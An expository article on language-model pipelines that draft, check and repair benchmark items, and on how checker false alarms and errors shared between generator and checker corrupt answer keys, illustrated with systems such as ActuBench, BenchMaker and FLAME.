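# Generator, diagnoser and corrector loops for building evaluation datasets, and how their errors corrupt benchmark items

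## What a generate, check and repair loop is

A benchmark for AI models is a set of test items and a way of scoring the answers. Developers report the share of items a model gets right and compare it with other models' scores. Traditionally people wrote the items, but in recent years researchers have begun using language models to write them, often in a loop. One model drafts an item, another looks for faults in it, and a third (or the first one again) edits the item to remove them.

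The loop catches many bad drafts, but it can also introduce errors. A check can flag a sound item as faulty, and an edit to one part of an item can leave the other parts out of date.

### The parts of an item

*ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) uses language models to build a set of exam questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. In one published item, the question, or stem, is to find the mean and variance of ln Y, given that Y = 4X², ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and X is a random variable whose logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and variance 0.09. The reference answer, or key, is (3.786, 0.36). The explanation, or rationale, is that ln Y = ln 4 + 2 ln X, so the mean is 1.386 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.786 and the variance is 2² × 0.09 = 0.36.

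Besides the key, the item has three wrong options, called distractors, each of which reproduces a likely mistake. Forgetting the ln 4 gives a mean of 2.4, doubling the variance instead of quadrupling it gives a variance of 0.18, and counting ln 4 twice gives a mean of 5.172. The item's evidence is a set of notes drawn from Wikipedia. The scoring rule requires the model to reply with a single letter, which a program compares with the key.

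Changing only X² to X³ in the question makes the right answer (4.986, 0.81), which is not among the four options. The question still reads well, and the rationale's arithmetic is still correct for the old Y, but a model that does the new calculation correctly can only score the point by luck.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many disciplines, and defined what agreement between an item's parts requires. They counted a problem as valid if it is self-consistent and specifies enough for a unique or properly qualified solution. An answer is valid if it is correct for that problem, including its units and format. A rationale must be sound and fit the answer. They passed only 668 items without changes, repaired 1,143, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. HLE's questions came from human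 contributors, so a loop did not cause these faults, but they show how an error in one part spoils another. One item concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The rationale was that small numerical differences between hardware routines would push the rate below 1, and the answer key followed it, although in theory the rate is exactly 1. In a chemistry item, wrong molecular masses in the question made the equations impossible to satisfy, so no answer key could have been right.

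Zhai and colleagues point out that faults in the rationale alone do not change HLE scores, because the usual evaluation uses only the problem and the answer. These faults matter more inside a loop, where the models that check and edit an item often read its rationale too.

The remaining parts of an item can also become inconsistent with each other. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, note that a distractor may be defensible as a second answer. This ruins an item scored on a single best answer but is harmless in one that asks for all correct options. They also describe work by Arif and colleagues in which questions made from lecture videos depend on a diagram visible in the video. Such a question works for someone watching the lecture but fails as a standalone item because the diagram is missing.

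In programming benchmarks, the scoring rule is a set of tests that the submitted code must pass, and these tests can be wrong even when the task description is fine. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of that coding benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Tasks in which a model acts in an environment need more parts. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for building tests of robots and other embodied agents, requires a starting state that can be restored, a feasible instruction, a valid set of actions and a program that checks whether the goal was reached.

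### Three roles under many names

The generator is the model or program that drafts an item. The diagnoser checks whether the item is defective and, if so, describes the defect. The corrector edits the item in response to that diagnosis. One model can fill several of these roles.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a pipeline with only two agents, a "designer" and a "verifier". The designer drafts multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and also repairs them, so it is both generator and corrector. It also does some of the diagnosing, because it checks each question for undefined notation and missing assumptions, and fills the gaps it finds, before the question goes to the verifier. The verifier then checks the worked solution, the answer key and the distractors, and sends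 back a report when something fails.

In other systems, the check applies to something other than a finished item. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), which builds software engineering benchmarks from a written specification, a judge reviews the construction plan before any agent starts work on individual tasks. If the judge requests information that the specification, the rules and the generating model cannot supply, the system asks the researcher. Embodied-BenchForge can repair or roll back the templates behind its items as well as the items themselves. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) presents BenchHarness, in which a "Benchmark Executor" writes the items and a "Guidance Agent" studies the answers of a model that has taken the test. The Guidance Agent checks whether the items that the model got wrong are valid, then writes advice for the next round of items, whereas FLAME's verifier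 sends the same question back for editing.

These differences make an agent's label a poor guide to what it does. An agent called a verifier may only filter out questions, or it may trigger a rewrite. If it wrongly flags a sound question, filtering loses that question, while rewriting may turn it into a bad one.

### Why builders automate, and an early design

The plainest reason to automate this work is that it saves money and expert time. Islam and colleagues produced 1,854 problems for $515, about 28 cents each. Their two domain experts, who inspected samples, needed about 24 minutes per problem. At that pace, inspecting every problem would take roughly 740 hours, excluding any time spent writing or repairing them.

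Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores have reached a ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the best models, so someone has to write a harder one. Public test items can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall an answer instead of working it out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, where three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised some of the original fixes and could reproduce them. A pipeline that can write new items on demand helps somewhat, though Schmidt concedes that any generated item released to the public may also end up in training data.

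*BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) cites all of these pressures as reasons for its early system, which divides the work among four agents. One of its examples is an existing calendar-scheduling test that OpenAI's o1-preview model had already saturated. Most of that test's problems involved two people and a single day. To build a replacement, a planning agent first proposes the parameters of a problem (how many participants, how many days) and the constraints on its solution (a meeting length, a buffer before and after). A generation agent writes code that samples from these ranges and turns each sample into a prompt. A verification agent checks whether the prompt is clear, contains all its constraints, states them consistently and has a solution. An evaluation agent writes code that scores a proposed meeting on each constraint. This code replaces an answer key because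 a scheduling problem can have several correct answers.

All four agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o. The developers reviewed and edited the plans, code and prompts before the system used them. They made two benchmarks of 2,000 problems each, one on scheduling and one on writing long texts under constraints. In the writing task, only 73% of the generated problems passed the feasibility check. The generation agent tended to write position constraints that contradicted its order constraints.

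BenchAgents has no corrector. It drops any problem that fails a check, which keeps the process simple and leaves the remaining problems unchanged. However, if problems with intricate constraints fail more often, the finished benchmark will contain fewer of them than planned. To test the model's checks, two human annotators judged 50 unfiltered problems from each benchmark. The checks matched their verdicts in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the check.

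### One item through ActuBench

Schmidt's pipeline, published in April 2026, adds the repair step. Each item begins with a learning objective from the syllabus of the International Actuarial Association. For the log-normal question above, the objective is to create new distributions by multiplying by a constant or raising to a power. Agent A (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its reasoning mode) turns the objective into a Wikipedia search, and a cheaper model condenses the articles into notes. Agent A then drafts the question, the answer key and the rationale from these notes. It is instructed to leave only one defensible answer, state any assumption that answer needs, and use only knowledge that can be traced to the notes.

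Agent C, which ran on OpenAI's o3, then checks the draft. It receives the objective, the notes, the question, the key and the rationale, but Schmidt withholds the drafting prompt and the drafter's identity. Agent C either passes or fails the draft. If it fails the draft, it lists the issues, which can be factual errors, ambiguities, missing assumptions or the wrong level of difficulty.

Suppose the first draft of the log-normal question had given the spread of ln X as 0.09 without saying whether this was a variance or a standard deviation. The variance of ln Y would be 0.36 if 0.09 is a variance, but 0.0324 if it is a standard deviation. Agent C should fail this draft for a missing assumption. The draft and the failure report then go back to Agent A, which gets one attempt at a repair and should add the word "variance". Agent C then checks the revised item. If the item fails again, it is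 flagged as a failure but stays in the set and still moves on to the next stage.

Agent B, the same Sonnet model without the reasoning mode, then writes the three distractors, each with a note on the mistake it is meant to catch. Agent C checks all four options together for duplicates, options nobody would choose and distractors that happen to be correct. Agent B may repair the set once, and Agent C re-checks it.

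The loop writes the distractors after it repairs the question, so repairing the question cannot leave the distractors out of date. But when the second check finds that a distractor is also correct, the loop can only write a new set of distractors, although the cause may be a loosely worded question.

The pool for the multiple-choice benchmark held 200 items. Agent C flagged roughly three in five drafts (about 120) at the first check. About three quarters of those (about 90) passed after the single repair, and around one in six of all items (about 30) stayed in the set with a failure flag. Agent C also flagged just under half of the distractor sets, most of which Agent B repaired on its one attempt.

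Schmidt takes these figures as evidence that independent checking works. Agent C's flag rate was well above the rates in preliminary trials where the drafting model checked its own output, and Schmidt suggests this is because a model tends to miss its own errors. That explanation is plausible, but an overly strict or careless checker could also produce a high flag rate. Without a separate judgment of the drafts, nobody can tell how many of the 120 were really defective.

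The repair figure has a related weakness, because the agent that flags a question also checks the edit. "Three quarters repaired" means that three quarters of the flagged questions later passed Agent C's check. Some of those edits surely fixed real faults, but others may have reworded a sound question until it passed. If Agent C missed a wrong answer key in the first round, it may well miss it in the second.

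Schmidt reports no review of the items by actuaries, but readers can inspect the items, which are public, and the test results give indirect evidence of their quality. On the 100 items that Schmidt kept for the multiple-choice benchmark, chosen because models most often missed them, four models agreed with the key 98 times. Wrong keys must be rare in that set, unless strong models share the generator's mistakes. The agreement also suggests that many of the remaining flags were false alarms or concerned flaws that did not change which option was best. However, this evidence is weakened because o3, the model behind Agent C, is one of the four, and because a model can often guess which option the writer of a vague question had in mind.

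### What to ask of any loop

A reader can learn a lot about a new pipeline by asking who checks the items, what the checker sees, who edits the items, and what happens to an item that still fails. The answers are quite different for three of the systems above.

| System | Who checks | What the checker sees | Who edits | Items that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchAgents (Butt and colleagues) | The same model that drafts, plus code it wrote | The prompt and the constraints behind it | Nobody | Dropped |
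| ActuBench (Schmidt) | A different model | Notes, question, key and rationale, and later all four options | The agent that wrote the faulty part | Kept with a flag |
| FLAME (Islam and colleagues) | Mostly a different model | The textbook chapter, the question, the key and a worked solution | The agent that drafted the question | Discarded after a set number of retries |

Builders disagree most about what the checker should see. A checker that sees the answer key and a fluent rationale may simply accept them. In a label-blind check, the checker instead works out the answer without seeing the key, and a program or a person then compares the two. Zhai and colleagues did this in their audit of HLE, where several models made up to eight attempts at each problem and human experts weighed the results. Islam and colleagues defend showing the checker the solution. In FLAME, the designer builds the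 solution before it writes the question, and they argue that checking each step of a given solution is easier and more reliable than solving a hard problem from scratch. Their experts independently solved a random sample of the machine learning questions and found 3 wrong keys in 100.

Both who edits an item and how much they may change matter. In FLAME, when the verifier reports a substantive fault, the designer may change the question, the options or the answer key, and the edited item then goes through the checks again from the start. Otherwise, an edit made to satisfy one check could make the item fail a check it had already passed.

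The acceptance rule, the condition under which an item enters the dataset, determines what happens to failed items. Schmidt kept the flagged items for completeness and says that studies needing only verified items could exclude them. It matters to users of such a dataset whether the published version keeps the flags, because a score computed over all the items gives the flagged ones the same weight as the rest.

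## How the generator drafts items and which defects it introduces

The number and kind of defects a loop has to catch depend largely on how the generator drafts items. In the simplest method, a model writes the whole item from a topic. Other methods give the model a source text, have a program compute the answer before the model writes the question, or specify everything except the wording in advance.

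### One word problem drafted four ways

Suppose a builder asks a model for a primary-school problem about shopping and specifies nothing else. The model might write, "Maya buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen at $2. How much change does she get from $20?" Its answer key, $6, is correct, but nothing in the method guarantees that. The model could also have given $8 as the key or left out the price of the pen. Over a hundred such requests, it may write much the same problem each time, changing little more than the child's name.

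Now suppose the model works from a shop's price list. Notebooks cost $4 and pens $2, and a footnote offers a free pen with every three notebooks. A program can check that the prices in the question appear in the source, but it can't easily check that the model used the source properly. A model that overlooks the footnote will again give $6 as Maya's change, although she should get $8. The question might also mention "the offer" without explaining it, which would make it impossible to answer without the price list.

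In answer-first drafting, a program picks the numbers, computes 20 − (3 × 4 + 2) = 6 and passes the calculation to a model, which turns it into a story. The arithmetic is correct as long as the program is right, but the story may not match it. If the model writes "three notebooks for $4", many readers will take $4 as the price of all three and answer $14. A builder can guard against this by translating the finished text back into a calculation and checking that the answer is the same. *CaDO* (Yu and Luo, 2026) does this for the training examples it generates.

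The risk is much greater if the model receives only the answer and has to invent the calculation. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for a matching question. For the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" It then answered its own question correctly, with 77. When the answers were numbers, the models were much worse at writing questions than at answering them, and they often failed by writing questions that took several steps to solve. With names and other textual answers, they were slightly better at writing the question. Those models are now old, but supplying the whole calculation avoids the problem.

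With a fixed specification, the builder sets the question type (change from a purchase), the facts the question may use, the answer formula and the reply format. A program fills in the numbers and the key, and the model only varies the phrasing. This guarantees the planned mix of question types and correct arithmetic. The model can still depart from the specification, for example by wording the question as how much Maya spent, which makes the key of $6 wrong. And if the formula is wrong, every item that uses it will have the same fault.

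### What BenchMaker found wrong with free writing

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, measured the weaknesses of free writing and built a system called BenchMaker to reduce them. They gave GPT-4o mini a short description of the ability to test and had it write items on maths, language understanding and commonsense reasoning. They compared these items with three human-written benchmarks, MATH, MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag. A judge model scored the answer keys for correctness. It tended to give lower scores when it wrote longer analyses, so the team corrected for length. They also rescaled the results so that each human-written benchmark scored 1.

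On this scale, free writing scored only 0.69 for correct answer keys in maths and about 0.88 in the other two areas. Its vocabulary was also less varied than that of the human-written items. The difficulty levels the model aimed for correlated only weakly with how often other models failed the items (0.04 in language understanding).

To increase variety, BenchMaker gives the model randomly chosen attributes for each item, has it write five candidates, and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples in the prompt. To reduce errors in the answer keys, the model checks each part of an item as it writes and starts again if it finds an error. It also answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and chooses between them.

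BenchMaker replaced the model's own difficulty rating with the share of the model's answers that disagree with the key, which raised the correlation with actual difficulty to about 0.4. It then shows the model the hardest items so far and prompts it to write a harder one.

These remedies partly work against each other. In maths, the steps for improving the keys raised the score for key correctness from 0.66 to 0.99, but the models' error rate on the hardest items fell from 0.55 to 0.43. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some items had looked hard only because their keys were wrong. The measures for increasing difficulty then raised the error rate to 0.65, about the same as for MATH, but lowered the key score to 0.92. This may be partly because a wrong key raises the measured error rate just as real difficulty does, so a search for the hardest items tends to pick up defective ones.

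The team also checked 80 random items by hand. Three had wrong keys and three had confusing questions, a defect rate of 7.5%. The judge model flagged five items, but only three of them were among those six. The judge's scores are only a rough guide, so BenchMaker's score of 1.03 for its language-understanding keys doesn't mean that all those keys were correct.

### Why matching rankings do not show that items are correct

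Across 21 models, scores on BenchMaker's language-understanding items had a correlation of 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro. The correlations for maths and commonsense reasoning were 0.931 and 0.946. The MMLU-Pro correlation is good evidence that the generated test measures something close to what MMLU-Pro measures, but weak evidence about any individual item, because it is calculated only from each model's total score.

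If a fifth of the items in a four-option test have random keys, every model will match the key on about a quarter of those items. A model that gets 90% of the sound items right will score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25 = 77%. Models that get 70% and 50% right will score 61% and 45%. The ranking doesn't change, and the correlation with the true scores is 1.

If K is the share of items with random keys, θ a model's accuracy on the sound items and p its chance of matching a random key, the model's expected score is (1 − K)θ + Kp. Yuan and colleagues use this formula to argue that imperfect keys can leave a ranking unchanged, which is true if p is the same for every model. But a model that makes the same mistakes as the generator will match the generator's wrong keys more often than other models do, and can move up the ranking.

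A high correlation was also easier to get because the 21 models varied widely in ability, from small ones such as Vicuna 7B to DeepSeek-V3. Almost any reasonable test would rank the strongest of these above the weakest. Ranking models of nearly equal ability would be a harder check.

Averages can hide disagreement too. *YourBench* (2025) describes a system that writes questions from documents, and reports using it to recreate seven subjects of the MMLU benchmark from Wikipedia pages. Ranking the models by average score gave exactly the same order as the original benchmark. But the correlation between the two versions was only 0.38 when calculated from each model's score in each subject. Those subject scores matter to someone choosing a model for astronomy or anatomy.

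### MedBenchAgent and the fixed specification

*MedBenchAgent* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds tests for models that interpret medical images. The system starts from collections of breast scans already annotated with, for example, the diagnosis or the type of finding. Agents propose tasks that these annotations can support. For each task, they specify which annotation supplies the answer, how to score a reply and how to phrase the question. Researchers reviewed these plans before the system locked them.

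For each scan, ordinary code derives the answer from the annotation and arranges the options where needed. A language model writes only the question. Another model call checks the question for ambiguity, unsupported details and clues to the answer, but can't change the answer.

The team audited 1,000 random items. In all of them the answer followed from the annotations, and 994 passed on every criterion. Four of the six failures were meant to ask what type of finding a mammogram showed, but asked for its BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a finding is. This is like asking how much Maya spent when the answer key gives her change. The other two questions contained details that the annotations didn't support.

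The failure rate of 0.6% is very low, but the audit only compared items with the annotations and the specification, so an item based on a scan that a clinician had mislabelled would still have passed. The audit also covered only tasks that the system had identified correctly. Of the 23 tasks the system proposed, 3 did not match the list researchers had drawn up beforehand. Deciding what to test was therefore a much bigger source of error than writing the questions.

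Correct answer keys also don't prevent guessing. When the team blurred the images, the accuracy of four medical models fell by 6 to 18 percentage points, so the images matter. But three models still beat the 27% expected from random guessing, and one reached 38%. On a measure that gives every answer category equal weight, all four did worse than random guessing. They were probably choosing common categories, which works just as well when the key is correct.

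### Valid items can be too easy

An item can also be sound but too easy to be useful. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) tested this on two reading benchmarks written by people. CondaQA asks about the implications of negated statements, and DROP asks questions that require reasoning about quantities. Both come with edited versions of their passages or questions. For example, one CondaQA passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car. In the edited version only the car survives, which changes the answer to whether he could still use his guitar.

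The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from the original CondaQA and DROP benchmarks and had it write new questions and edits. The instructions for human writers produced few valid questions when used as prompts, so the researchers rewrote the prompts over several rounds. With the final prompts, the model wrote several questions per passage, and further model calls filtered them. One of the researchers judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid under the original guidelines. The final DROP prompt had scored 100% in a trial of 16 questions, so the small trial overstated its validity rate. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and human-written versions side by side, and often preferred the generated ones because they followed the guidelines more closely.

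To compare difficulty, the team kept only generated items that one member had judged valid and whose answers at least two of three people agreed on. The table gives five models' scores in percent, with the human-written version before the arrow and the generated version after it. A CondaQA bundle pairs a question with the original passage and three edited ones, and a model must answer correctly for all four passages. The DROP score measures word overlap with the answer key.

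| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA full bundles | DROP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

Every model scored much higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones. The CondaQA results are more mixed, and there even the ranking of the models changed: Llama came first on the human-written bundles and last on the generated ones. However, the percentages are consistent with samples of only about 44 bundles, so a few different answers could change the order.

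Two other factors may have skewed the comparison. DROP's original writers had to produce questions that an older model couldn't answer, while the generated questions didn't have to meet that requirement. The team also screened the generated items for validity and agreement just before the comparison but did not screen the originals again, so some of the originals may be harder only because they are flawed. But the gap on DROP is so large that these factors probably don't explain all of it.

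### Newer evidence on difficulty

Later results suggest that generated items are not always easier, but *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) found the same pattern as Gill and colleagues. Systems that look up documents before answering did consistently worse on human questions than on questions that GPT-4o had written from the documents. The generated questions tended to be specific, such as which award an actor won at a particular festival, and the top search result was often enough to answer them. Real users asked vaguer questions. The generated tests still ranked different search settings well, but they were unreliable for choosing between language models.

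On the other hand, the MMLU questions that *YourBench* recreated were harder than the originals. The paper reports that people judged about 85% of the system's questions valid, but they didn't rate the recreated MMLU questions, so defects may account for some of the extra difficulty. BenchMaker's hardest items were about as hard as those of MATH and MMLU-Pro, and harder than HellaSwag's. It seems that generators tend to write easy questions by default, but that a pipeline designed to raise difficulty can produce harder ones.

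Asking a model for harder questions is still unreliable. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' difficulty ratings with data from a large reading and writing test, and found that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard the items were. Builders increasingly measure difficulty from other models' answers instead. The method in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) has a model rewrite items towards a target difficulty, then uses other models' answers to estimate how difficult the rewritten items are. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, the builders ran four models on 2,200 generated questions and reviewed by hand the 1,013 that at most two models got right. All four models missed 147 of these, which may be very hard but may also be ambiguous or impossible to answer.

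Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, provide further evidence that harder questions are more often defective. They had several models write nearly 17,000 questions and removed those that failed automatic checks. The checks removed about 4% of the questions that the generators had labelled easiest and 20% of those labelled hardest. The removal rate also varied by generator, from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. They did not compare the questions' difficulty with that of the human-written benchmarks they started from, so the study doesn't show whether newer generators still write easier items than people do.

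Some of the removed questions may have been sound. Two people inspected a sample of 146 items and found fatal flaws in only 5, whereas the checks had removed about 11% of all questions, some for formatting faults. The checks may be especially likely to flag hard questions wrongly. In BenchMaker's tests, the judge model gave harder questions lower correctness scores even in the human-written MATH benchmark, where the researchers expected every answer key to be right.

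## How the diagnoser decides, and how it errs

A diagnoser can miss a defective item, which then goes into the benchmark, or wrongly flag a sound one, which the loop may rewrite. The number of these false alarms depends on the kind of check and the information the diagnoser has. Their share of all flags also depends on how many drafts were defective.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A diagnoser's sensitivity is the share of defective items that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. If d is the share of drafts that are defective, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

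precision = s·d / (s·d + f·(1 − d))

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are defective. The diagnoser flags 80% of the defective drafts and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 80 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so only 47% of the flags are right. If the loop drops the flagged drafts, 830 remain, of which 20 are defective. This lowers the defect rate from 10% to 2.4% but discards 90 sound drafts. If the loop rewrites the flagged drafts instead, more than half of the drafts it rewrites had nothing wrong with them.

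The same diagnoser becomes less precise as the generator improves. If 300 of 1,000 drafts were defective, 240 of the diagnoser's 310 flags would be right (77%). If only 20 were defective, 16 of its 114 flags would be right (14%). A builder who switches to a better generator and keeps the old diagnoser will see fewer flags, but a larger share of them will lead to unnecessary repairs.

Real checks can do worse than 47%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of published cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question when at least half of a group of models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then looked up 998 of the flagged questions in authoritative sources. It found the key correct in 653 cases, the key wrong in 238, and both the key and the models' answer wrong in 16. It couldn't settle the other 91. Only about a quarter of the flags were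 right. This low rate was acceptable because the audit used the flags only to choose questions for a closer look, but a loop that rewrote every flagged question would have changed at least 653 items whose keys were correct.

Studies of code review suggest that language models tend to raise false alarms when they look for faults. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking models for their reasoning before their verdict produced the largest improvement.

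A loop also has to ask its diagnoser for more than a verdict, because the corrector needs to know what to fix. Asking for more can raise the false-alarm rate. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), reviewers rejected programs labelled correct 5.4 percentage points more often when they had to supply an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. Some of those rejections were justified because the labels were wrong. After the researchers corrected the labels, reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when giving all three, a gap of 2.2 points.

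### Checking with the key in view or hidden

The simplest check is to give a model the question, the answer key and usually the rationale, and ask whether they are right. The model may accept a wrong key.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked students' answers more accurately when they had a correct solution to compare with. When given a deliberately false solution, they gave some correct answers almost no marks. An earlier verdict can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on a classification task fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when its input included a wrong label from an earlier judgment. Of the 167 cases it had classified correctly without that label, 17 changed to the wrong label. With an added warning, only 7 of 163 changed.

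*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Judges often ignored a reference answer that contradicted what they had learned in training, even though their task was to mark against it. This tendency would help a diagnoser overrule a wrong key, but it would also make the diagnoser reject a correct key where its own learning was wrong. All three studies are about marking answers, not checking test items, but they suggest that a model's verdict on a key depends partly on the key and partly on what the model would have answered anyway, in proportions that are hard to predict.

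A label-blind solver doesn't see the answer key, so the key can't bias its answer. But when the two differ, either may be wrong. On hard questions the mistake is often the solver's, so this check tends to flag the items that a builder of a difficult benchmark wants to keep. It also doesn't assess the rationale, and it can pass an ambiguous question if the solver happens to choose the intended reading.

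Hiding the answer key also doesn't prevent the solver from repeating the generator's mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly, they had it solve the question again without seeing its first answer. In 79% of these cases, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it. A label-blind check by the same model would have found nothing wrong with those items.

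### Errors that generator and diagnoser share

Checks like these catch an error only when the solver's answer differs from the key. In the earlier word problem about Maya's shopping, a generator that overlooks the free pen writes a key of $6 instead of $8. A solver that also overlooks the pen gets $6 too, so the item passes with the wrong key.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how often this happens when two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

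p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will be accepted by both. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the share accepted by both rises to 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either model's accuracy.

The usual advice is to take the diagnoser from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families and found that this helped less than expected. Pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both methods read the verdict from a model's internal activations, not from its written reply.)

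A more accurate diagnoser from the same family can be a better choice than a weaker one from a different family. Suppose two models each accept 30% of false claims. By the formula, they both accept 16.6% of false claims if the correlation is 0.36, and 14.5% if it is 0.26. Halving one model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers the first figure to 10.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues can also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They show both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers follow the same pattern as if both were right. The method therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors and can't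 show that there are none.

Larger comparisons confirm that models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

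Adding models therefore provides less new evidence than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judge models carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Figures like these may somewhat overstate how often models share errors, because they assume the benchmark's answer key is correct. When the key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

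Jin and colleagues tested the question most relevant to a loop, whether a model is especially likely to pass its own mistakes. Each of their six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them, and every model was more likely to accept its own. After adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

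In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 37 models on nine benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Filtering answers improved accuracy least when a model checked its own work and most when the checker came from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to pass wrong answers from their own family. These results favour a diagnoser from another family more strongly than those of Gorbett and colleagues do. The test was also closer to a loop, because the models judged answers written by other models rather than a fixed list of claims.

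A model can still find some of its own errors if the check gives it something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can concentrate on a single claim, look up a source or redo a calculation without needing a different model. Jin and colleagues built a check on this principle. The model first names the visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one. A fresh call then describes that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and the description determines which answer is accepted. This let through 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best method that only hid the answer. A preliminary version caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the correct ones.

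*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that builders must test a diagnoser on its generator's own errors, because a diagnoser can be excellent at finding random errors and still pass the ones its generator tends to make. Planted defects are convenient because the builder knows where they are, but they may be easier to find than the generator's own errors.

### The same model as a hostile reviewer

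In Schmidt's ActuBench, a different model checks the items without seeing the drafting prompt. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the same model drafts and checks each item in one conversation. The pipeline writes English questions for American pupils in grades 1 to 12, not tests for AI models. The model first drafts an item as a curriculum architect. It is then told to act as a hostile reviewer and break the item, with the draft and often its own reasoning still in view.

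For fill-in-the-blank questions, the instructions tell the reviewer to attack each item in five ways. The reviewer puts every accepted answer into the blank and deletes those that change the meaning. It looks for three to five correct answers that the key leaves out, and checks whether the words before the blank give the answer away. It also checks whether the passage already answers the question, and checks the claims in the explanation. It then returns a corrected item instead of a verdict, so it acts as both diagnoser and corrector, and leaves no separate flags from which to calculate its precision.

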